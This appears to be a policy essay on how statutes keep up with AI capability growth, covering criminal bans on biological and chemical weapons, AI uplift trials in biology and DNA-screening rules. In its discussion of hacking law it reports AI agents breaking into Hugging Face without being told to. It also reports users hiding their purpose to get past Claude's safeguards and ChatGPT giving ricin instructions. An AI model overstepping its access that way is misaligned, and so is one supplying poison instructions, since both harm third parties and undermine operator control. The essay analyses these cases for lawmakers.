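METR reached a more worrying conclusion after more than two months inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. Specialists had not expected this much acceleration. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A legislature that tried to write the coming year's capabilities into a statute would have needed a more accurate forecast than his.

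Both findings can be right, because METR's estimate concerns tasks that are easy to check and Naam's concerns ordinary work, which is often hard to check. METR's estimate may be the better guide for cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell whether an exploit works and try again if it doesn't. The claim that dangerous capabilities advance within months is therefore well supported for cyberattacks, but these measurements don't show whether it holds for biology.

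### How long rules take

The table compares two statutes with an executive policy. It shows the time from the formal start of each process to the date when the government could enforce the main duties or the rule takes full effect.

| Stage | EU AI Act | California's SB 53, on frontier developers | US DNA screening policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 21 April 2021: Commission proposes the law | 7 January 2025: a senator introduces the bill | 5 May 2025: the president orders a new policy |
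| Final text | 13 June 2024: EU institutions sign it | 29 September 2025: the governor signs it | 5 November 2026: the White House issues it |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2026: Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models | 1 January 2026: the law takes effect | October 2027: full force |
| Time from start | 63 months | 12 months | 29 months |

The quickest of the three measures is a statute, California's law. The DNA policy needed no vote in any legislature and will still take more than twice as long, so legislative procedure did not cause its delay. The European figure depends on which duties are counted. The Act's first bans applied in February 2025, 45 months after the proposal, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the first duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

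Two of the processes look slower when counted from an earlier start. California's took 23 months if counted from an earlier bill on frontier models, which was introduced in February 2024 and which the governor vetoed. The DNA policy will take almost eighteen years from first notice to full force. The US health department gave notice of voluntary guidance for suppliers in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) and issued a broader version in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The White House followed with OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which made screening a condition of federal research money. A year later the new president ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

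If the four-month doubling time held from the order of May 2025 to October 2027, those 29 months would contain about seven doublings (29 / 4 ≈ 7), enough to multiply a time horizon by 2⁷ = 128. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and 128 times that is about 235 hours, or six working weeks. With the older seven-month doubling time, the same period would contain just over four doublings, giving a horizon of roughly 32 hours. METR's current tasks could not confirm either figure, since both are well above 16 hours.

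The DNA policy works by controlling who can buy DNA. A model that is better at programming doesn't change that, so seven doublings would not make the policy 128 times weaker. AI threatens the policy if it helps someone design a dangerous sequence that the screening software fails to recognise, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) wants the government to test that software against AI-designed sequences.

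Delay does harm even if AI does not advance. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, relays a criticism from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the new US policy on synthetic DNA covers newly made machines that print DNA in the laboratory, but not the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but does not require them to. This is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma, because every year of waiting added machines that the eventual rule would not cover.

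### Laws that name an act or a result

Many laws restrict a technology without describing it. A murder statute doesn't list weapons, so it needs no amendment when someone invents a new one. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, if their type and quantity have no peaceful justification. The convention was written decades before anyone could design a pathogen with an AI model, but its wording still covers such a pathogen.

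A law can also set a result that a product must achieve, and such wording can last as technology changes. In 1988 the US Congress banned guns that a metal detector could not pick up. Nobody could print a gun at home then, but the ban applied to the printed pistol of 2013, and its designers told users to insert a block of steel to comply. The ban is difficult to enforce, though, because the police might never learn that someone had broken the law by leaving the block out.

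US rules on biology have been moving in this direction. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy on federally funded research that replaces a system based mainly on lists of pathogens with one based on outcomes. The policy can cover work on any biological agent that might become more transmissible, for example. This broader test is less likely to become outdated, but it is harder to apply. A laboratory could check a list in minutes, whereas its institution now has to assess every life-science project, including those nobody had thought risky.

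DNA suppliers met the same difficulty in October 2026, when their standard was due to switch from screening for sequences that resemble listed ones to screening for what a sequence does. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The White House replaced the whole framework about three weeks after the deadline. A rule about function may go out of date slowly, but companies still need guidance on how to follow it.

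A ban on autonomous weapons attacking without human approval would likewise prohibit an act, and it would apply to any model that an army installed. It would not settle what counts as approval, which is the problem that the scattering tank formation raises for the Pentagon's definitions. Some laws have to describe the technology. A legislature that wants only the most advanced developers to test their models has to specify which developers it means, and compute thresholds are one imperfect way to do so.

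### What survives an outdated definition

Outdated wording usually makes a law less accurate before it makes it useless. Marchant gives the example of American air pollution law. Congress tied cities' deadlines for reducing ozone to a particular ozone standard, but the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. When the agency did so, the deadlines no longer made sense as written. In 2001 the Supreme Court told the agency to find a reasonable way of applying the mismatched provisions, so the careless drafting caused litigation and delay but did not free polluters from control.

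An old definition can also restrict too much. US limits on encryption exports still restricted large companies after foreign users had found strong encryption elsewhere, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the pacing argument.

The institutions a law sets up can stay in use after the definition of what it covers changes. When Congress extended its pathogen controls from transfers to possession, it could build on the CDC's existing register and inspections. It also told the health department to review the list of dangerous agents at least every two years, so the department can add a newly recognised pathogen without another statute.

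Reporting duties in AI laws could be similarly valuable. Even if a compute threshold becomes outdated, an office that receives reports of dangerous incidents can learn about new capabilities while they are still fairly easy to control, which eases the knowledge half of Collingridge's dilemma. METR's investigation of Anthropic shows the weakness of relying on developers' invitations instead. Anthropic was allowed to redact non-public information, and METR said the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful. A statute could require a developer to give such evidence to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would also need power to act on the reports, because reporting alone doesn't restrain anyone.

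### Drafting for change, and its price

Marchant's volume proposes many ways to make law more adaptable, from faster rule-making to specialised courts. The most familiar is delegation, which lets an agency update the details without another vote. But in 1982 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that agencies would update old statutes too rarely, favour the companies they regulated and answer too little to the majority. He wanted judges to do the updating, which would give unelected people even more power over the text of the law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, still lists capture by the regulated industry as a risk for rules on DNA synthesis.

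Agencies also need money to do the work delegated to them. The DNA policy gives much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, but makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the policy but doubted that the money would arrive, 王 reports. A rule that depends on an unfunded agency could be out of date even if the statute behind it is flexible.

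Scheduled reviews keep governments from forgetting to revisit a rule, but don't oblige them to change it. The DNA policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI proposes that a statute require one every two. At a four-month doubling time, there would be twelve doublings in four years and six in two, so large changes could occur even within the shorter interval. More frequent reviews take staff away from enforcement and give lobbyists more chances to weaken the rule.

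A sunset clause is stricter, because the law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This removes obsolete rules, but it also lets a deadlocked legislature end a useful one by doing nothing. The US ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons", passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. Congress has repeatedly renewed the ban on undetectable guns, which also had an expiry date. A law on AI-enabled weapons with a sunset clause could expire during a political dispute about something else.

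An adjustable threshold lets officials change a number without reopening the whole law. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold unless the Parliament or the member states' Council objects. California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, which keeps the decision with elected members but brings back the delay. Companies plan large training runs well in advance and reasonably want to know which rules will apply, which is harder when the threshold can change. Officials who can lower a threshold as models become more dangerous can usually also raise it under pressure from companies.

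Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and keeping other options open. Applied to AI, this favours a temporary restriction on publishing a dangerous model's weights, because a legislature can lift the restriction later but nobody can undo publication. Researchers and defenders would still lose the use of the model while the restriction lasts.

Legislatures can also act quickly after an attack, as Japan did after the sarin attack and Congress did after the anthrax letters, so statutes need not take years. But both laws came too late for the victims of those attacks, and lawmakers in a hurry tend to prepare for the attack they have just seen. Drafting a bill in advance shortens the wait and leaves more time to find its mistakes. Members of both parties have introduced DNA screening bills in the Senate and the House, but the bills will not stop any DNA orders until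 Congress passes one.

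## Criminal bans on biological and chemical weapons

Bills on DNA screening are pending in Congress, but older laws already make it a crime to produce or keep biological or chemical weapons, whatever tools the offender uses. In a case involving AI, the outcome depends mostly on what each person knew and intended, and on whether anyone obtained a pathogen or poison.

### The offences

Section 175 of the federal criminal code, the main US law on biological weapons, makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon" (U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, 2013). The maximum sentence is life in prison, including for attempts, threats and conspiracies.

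Section 175 comes from the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which implemented the Biological Weapons Convention in US law. Congress extended it to cover attempts in 1996 and widened it again after the anthrax letters of 2001. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, defines "use as a weapon" to include any purpose that is not peaceful. It also creates a lesser offence of knowingly possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, which prosecutors can prove without showing that the defendant planned to hurt anyone.

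Section 229, on chemical weapons, is broader. According to the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons*, it covers anyone who knowingly makes, possesses or uses such a weapon, and anyone who knowingly helps another person to do so "in any way". Under the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 229F*, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use.

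The basic offence in Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* does not include the word "knowingly", though British courts generally presume that such a serious crime requires a guilty state of mind. A person who passes on a pathogen commits an offence if they have "reason to believe" that someone is likely to keep or use it for a purpose that isn't peaceful. A supplier who ignored obvious warning signs could therefore be guilty without knowing the buyer's plans. Ireland's *Biological Weapons Act 2011*, as published by the Law Reform Commission, requires only recklessness about a hostile purpose for possession or transfer to be a crime.

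| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about the defendant's mind | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US: biological weapon (section 175(a)) | Knowing conduct, for a purpose that is not peaceful | Up to life |
| US: unjustified possession of a biological agent (section 175(b)) | Knowing possession | Up to 10 years |
| US: transfer of a listed pathogen to an unregistered person (section 175b) | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe, that the recipient is unregistered | Up to 5 years |
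| US: smallpox virus (section 175c) | Knowing conduct, whatever the purpose | 25 years to life |
| US: chemical weapon (section 229) | Knowing conduct; the intended purpose helps to decide whether the chemical is a weapon | Any term of years; death or life if someone dies |
| UK: transfer of a biological agent (1974 Act) | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that a use that isn't peaceful is likely | Up to life |

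### The kitchen cupboard case

The US Supreme Court narrowed section 229 in 2014 in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist who had repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the mailbox and car door handles of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with a chemical weapons offence, and she received six years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States*.

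The wording of the statute covered Bond because it treats any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm as toxic. An appeals court upheld her conviction but remarked that, under this definition, any American kitchen cupboard might hold chemical weapons. The Supreme Court then unanimously overturned the conviction. Six justices held that courts should not apply the statute to purely local crimes unless Congress had clearly said so. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the alternative was "a massive federal anti-poisoning regime". The other three thought that the text plainly covered Bond but that Congress had no power under the treaty to punish her. Justice Scalia complained that the majority had left a law whose exact limits nobody could work out.

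After Bond, prosecuting someone who uses a chatbot to plan a relative's poisoning is mostly left to the states, which can charge assault or attempted murder. Terrorism and assassination with chemical weapons remain federal crimes under section 229. It is less clear how a court would treat an attack on, say, a dozen colleagues.

### A question to a chatbot

A US court probably couldn't convict someone just for asking a chatbot how to make a biological weapon if they never obtained any materials. A conviction for attempt requires both the intention to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it, and reading instructions usually counts only as preparation. Trying to order a pathogen would be much more likely to count as a substantial step.

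Conspiracy law lets police arrest people at the planning stage, but it doesn't help much when someone plans with a chatbot instead of an accomplice. It requires an agreement between at least two people, and federal courts don't count an undercover officer who only pretends to agree. A chatbot is not a legal person, so it presumably wouldn't count either. Two friends who agree to make ricin may already be guilty of conspiracy, whereas one person who works out the same plan with a chatbot may not be. That person also has no accomplice who might go to the police.

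Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a user who asked ChatGPT how to prepare ricin and mentioned killing his parents. ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the authorities, and no federal rule required it to. People familiar with such exchanges could not tell whether users were making weapons or testing what the chatbots would say. This uncertainty makes it risky to criminalise asking such questions, since researchers and journalists ask them too.

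Qualified scientists pose a related problem. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, but Gounder objects that it did so voluntarily, without a legal safeguard in place. Section 175 could apply if such a scientist had a biological agent and a hostile purpose, but it expressly exempts "bona fide research", and much laboratory work can serve either purpose.

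### Materials in hand

Once a person has the agent, it makes no legal difference whether AI helped them get it. They face up to life in prison if prosecutors can prove they meant to use it as a weapon, and up to ten years if its type or quantity has no peaceful justification. Saved conversations with the AI may make that intent easier to prove.

Prosecutors have charged people with these offences before anyone was harmed. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) describes the case of Jeff Levenderis of Ohio, whose ricin was found in a coffee can in 2011. A jury convicted him of possessing it for use as a weapon, and he received six years. A federal appeals court rejected his argument that the Bond decision protected him too in 2015. WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) reports on a more recent defendant, who faces up to 15 years for alleged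 ricin possession. Neither account mentions AI.

No prosecution under either federal weapons statute appears to have depended on the use of AI. In the closest poisoning case, North Carolina prosecutors charged a woman in 2025 with attempted murder and food contamination, but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. Her husband has since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped her plan the poisoning, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. No court has ruled on his allegations.

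A federal explosives case also involved AI. After a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, investigators said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. He died in the blast. Prosecutors charged another man with supplying him chemicals, but the defendant died in custody before trial.

### A stranger with a published model

If a company publishes a model's weights and a stranger uses the model to make a toxin, the stranger is guilty of the usual offences, but the company almost certainly isn't. Section 175 punishes those who knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization", which doesn't obviously include a lone individual. The general federal law on aiding and abetting covers help to individuals, but the helper must intend the crime to take place. Section 229 covers help to "any person", but only if the helper acts knowingly.

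Another federal law provides up to 20 years in prison for teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction. It applies only if the teacher intends a violent crime or knows that the learner does. A developer who suspects that someone will misuse a model doesn't know that any particular user intends a violent crime. That would probably be true even if the company's own tests had shown that the model could help someone make such a weapon.

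British law is stricter on company officers but has the same gap. A director whose negligence led to a company's offence under the 1974 Act is also guilty. But the company must first have committed that offence, and model weights are neither biological agents nor toxins.

However, if a company runs the model on its own servers, learns that a particular group is making a weapon and continues to serve that group, prosecutors could argue that it knowingly assisted a crime. So a law based on knowledge is a greater risk to a company that monitors its customers than to one that publishes the model's weights and can't monitor anyone. Courts do treat a company as knowing a fact if it strongly suspected that fact and deliberately avoided confirming it, but the suspicion must be about something specific.

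### A break-in that nobody intended

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, for example by operating a computer. Someone who tells an agent to break into a network is guilty of hacking, just as if they had used any other software. It is harder to assign guilt when the agent breaks in without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at the code-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

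The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally without authorisation, or knowingly to send code that is meant to damage one. If an AI agent breaks into a computer when neither its user nor its developer intended it to, no one meets that requirement, and the agent itself can't stand trial. A prosecutor might argue that the company knew its agents could escape and ran them anyway. That would be recklessness, but the Act covers reckless damage only when it follows an intentional break-in. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) warns that existing law may offer no clear answer.

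In October 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, "or had reason to know", that an agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. The bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes damage. "Recklessly" is an odd word for software, and a court would have to decide what it meant. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley instead described users who deploy an agent recklessly, a more familiar test.

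The developer's offence resembles the British rule on transferring pathogens, since both can apply to someone who should have recognised the risk. But the developer's offence is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A pathogen supplier can look into one suspicious buyer, whereas nearly every capable coding model has some ability to hack, so convictions would depend largely on what safeguards courts considered reasonable. The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not make it easier to convict a company whose model helped someone make a toxin.

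### Other proposals and civil claims

A broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines partly as a system able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee in November 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass. A bill that Hawley and other senators announced in 2025 would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm themselves or others, Mollenkamp reported.

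Civil claims avoid the problem of criminal intent. The husband in North Carolina brings nine, including defective design and failure to warn, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Man sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped wife plan to poison him*. He only has to show that his account is more likely true than not. OpenAI and other companies have argued in similar cases that a chatbot's output is free speech rather than a product, and that they aren't directly responsible for users' crimes. The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* describes a separate bill that would classify AI systems as products.

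The prospect of damages might make a large company more careful. It would worry a small developer of open-weight models much less, because the damages from a mass poisoning could far exceed what the developer could pay.

### Early arrests and undiscovered weapons

The best argument for the criminal bans is that they let police act before an attack. Possession is enough for an arrest, and under the British Act a magistrate can issue a search warrant on reasonable suspicion that someone is about to commit an offence. Section 175, like the convention it implements, also covers agents designed with AI. Only the smallpox offence defines its subject partly by genetic sequence, and the general ban covers weapons that this definition leaves out.

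But police first have to find the weapon, and several of the American ricin cases came to light by luck. Levenderis had made his ricin ten years before anyone found it in his foreclosed house. Another man's was discovered after he went to hospital with breathing problems. ABC News' *Man charged after toxic letters sent to Trump, other leaders* reports that in 2018 investigators traced letters containing ground castor beans to a Navy veteran who had put his return address on at least two of the envelopes. Known cases leave out people who were careful enough not to be caught. AI could make detection easier when a company keeps the conversations and reports them, or harder when someone runs an open-weight model at home.

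The threat of prison did not deter the Palm Springs bomber, who was willing to die. Someone who expects never to be identified has little reason to fear any sentence, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect in the anthrax letters. A longer sentence for using AI would add little deterrence, since making a biological weapon already carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

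## How much AI helps people make biological weapons

Because prison does not deter every attacker, the law also has to deny attackers something they need. They need to know what to do, the hands-on skill to do it, and materials such as a pathogen, DNA and laboratory equipment. Someone who wants a pathogen that doesn't exist in nature also needs a design for it. General AI models, which most people use as chatbots, mainly offer knowledge, and biological design tools help with the design, but neither supplies materials.

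How much a chatbot adds to the risk depends on whether knowledge, skill or materials are hardest to get. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person has an 80% chance of working out what to do, a 5% chance of acquiring the skill and a 50% chance of getting the materials. If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%. A chatbot that made the knowledge certain would raise this only to 2.5%. One that also doubled the chance of acquiring the skill would raise it to 5%. If a law on suppliers then cut the chance of getting materials from 50% to 5%, the chance of success would fall to 0.5%, a quarter of the original risk even with the chatbot's help. Real chances aren't independent, since a trained biologist also finds it easier to obtain materials. But the example shows how people who agree about what information chatbots can provide can disagree about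 how dangerous they are.

### What novices achieve on a computer

AI models now outscore specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to troubleshoot experiments. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* (April 2025). A year later, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

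A model's test score doesn't show whether an untrained person can make use of the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on computer tasks that allowed up to 13 hours. They recruited 57 people, 47 of whom had a scientific or technical background. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little difficulty.

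*Novice Uplift?*, a critical review, points out that average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with AI still got most answers wrong. That is a 3.4-fold increase, so the headline figure presumably includes a statistical adjustment. Nobody in the study did any laboratory work.

Some specialists who test chatbots for AI companies are still alarmed. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes Stanford microbiologist David Relman as saying that a chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. That reply is more convincing for a chatbot that repeats a textbook than for one that helps a user find out why an experiment failed. Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase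 Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models could guide a motivated user towards a weapon.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, but no scientific instructions for the five tasks, which together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used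 AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this gap. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial's finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the lower rates they saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completion.

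The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. People with AI also got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices some benefit, but probably not a large one.

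A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways. The laboratory supplied the materials and equipment, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Other features of the trial may have made AI look less useful than it could be. For example, participants could consult it only during sessions, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture of their work.

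The trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models it tested. Setting it up took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), so by the time such trials produce results, newer models have usually replaced the ones tested. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Newer tests are mostly done on computers. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), for instance, grades plans for laboratory work but doesn't measure whether they improve results in the laboratory.

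### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

Some readers thought the trial confirmed that a lack of laboratory skill, rather than a lack of information, holds novices back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a decision people could make entirely on a computer.

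The notebooks showed that only 29 people with AI used the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had instead counted all 56 people with AI who requested the right pieces, many of whom had requested wrong pieces as well. Twelve successes out of 56 is only 21%, which made the difficulty seem to lie in the laboratory work.

Many of the failures therefore began with a wrong choice before any laboratory work, and the models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This is a good reason to expect a larger benefit in a new trial, but it doesn't show how much larger, because people who chose the wrong pieces might also have failed in the laboratory.

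### Skill, production and motive

Sceptics think better advice will not help much. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been published for decades. Novices still lack tacit knowledge, the feel and judgment that biologists acquire by failing repeatedly under an experienced supervisor. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student dozens of attempts.

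In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that this argument lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

The trial's results offer some support to both sides. More than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on tacit skill. Five people in that group completed all the core tasks without a teacher or a chatbot. But more than nine in ten people in each group did not complete them in eight weeks, even with all the supplies they needed. Lack of skill seems to stop most individuals for a while, but it is much less likely to stop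 a patient group that can recruit a biologist.

Someone who succeeds in the laboratory still has to produce enough of the agent and deliver it. Aum Shinrikyo, despite its wealth, never carried out a successful biological attack. But a contagious pathogen would need less production because it spreads from person to person, so these obstacles are weakest for the attacks that could kill the most people.

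The motive to make a biological weapon may be scarcer than the means. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, says that "most people don't want to do terrorism" and that the few who do rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears instead that many malicious people are harmless only because they lack ability, and that AI will supply it. Nobody knows how many such people there are. If Amodei is right, AI would increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, but a trial with volunteers can measure only the chance of success.

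### What developers report about their own models

AI companies rate their models' biological risk under safety policies they write themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating as a precaution, without firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and Google also tightened their safeguards that year, because the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons.

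Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The next month, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same ratings.

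The CB-2 finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because Anthropic had recently reworded the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but a model could greatly speed up a competent weapons team without meeting the new threshold.

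Outsiders can check little of this. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's CB-2 finding on a later model, Mythos 5.1, and noted how much the finding depended on evaluations by people rather than automated tests that others could rerun. Many developers have published even less. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial with people. That trial had 8 to 10 people in each group, and participants spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a weapon.

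Anthropic's CB-1 rating is consistent with the modest result of the laboratory trial. The rating applies to models about a year newer than those in the trial, and to people who may know more science than many of the trial's participants did. It is also partly a precaution, and no published experiment has shown a novice with a 2026 model completing the laboratory work. A company has reasons to bias such a rating in either direction, since a low rating makes a model easier to release and a high one advertises its power.

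### Skilled users and design tools

If a few capable people account for most of the danger, AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices. Anthropic blocked working scientists from using Claude but said it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. However, The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the scientists had hidden the purpose of their work to get around Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic had put lighter safeguards on older models such as Claude Opus 4 because it judged that they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. It has since tightened the rules for newer models.

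Biological design tools, which can propose sequences not found in nature, are useful mostly to people with this kind of training. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work announced in August 2026 by Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Their models designed complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

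Drew Endy, the Stanford biologist, told The New York Times in September that the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk was relatively limited, but that models built for biology could change this. The distinction between chatbots and biology models is becoming less useful to lawmakers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that general AI agents can now do some design work with biology models by themselves, so people who could not have operated those models before can now use them. Experts can use the same agents to try many more designs. Anthropic says Mythos 5 made its protein designers about ten times faster at parts of their work, but this is a company's account of its own product, and the work was drug design. Someone still has to grow a new design and test whether it works as predicted.

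### Where each view would have the law act

The disagreement about what holds attackers back leads to different laws.

| What attackers mainly lack | Where a law should act | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers of general AI models | Users of open-weight models |
| Hands-on skill | Laboratories that do experiments to order, and automated laboratories | People with ordinary scientific training |
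| Materials | Suppliers of DNA, pathogens and equipment | Insiders with authorised access; makers of plant poisons |
| A new design | Developers of design tools, and the DNA suppliers who would have to recognise the result | Users of small tools that are already public |
| Motive | Police and prosecutors | The rare person whom nobody suspects |

The usefulness of controls on materials depends least on who is right about how much AI helps. They hinder both a novice with a good chatbot and an expert with a new design, provided that suppliers can recognise what the expert is ordering. In a June 2026 open letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity specialists in asking for a law that requires DNA suppliers to screen orders. They warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode" (quoted by Senator Ossoff's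 office, 2026). ChinaTalk notes that most of the burden would fall on DNA suppliers rather than AI developers, so such a law would also suit the AI companies.

A scientist who already works with dangerous pathogens, as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters did, would not need to order anything. The more AI helps such people, the stronger the case for also regulating AI developers.

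## Laws that require DNA orders to be screened

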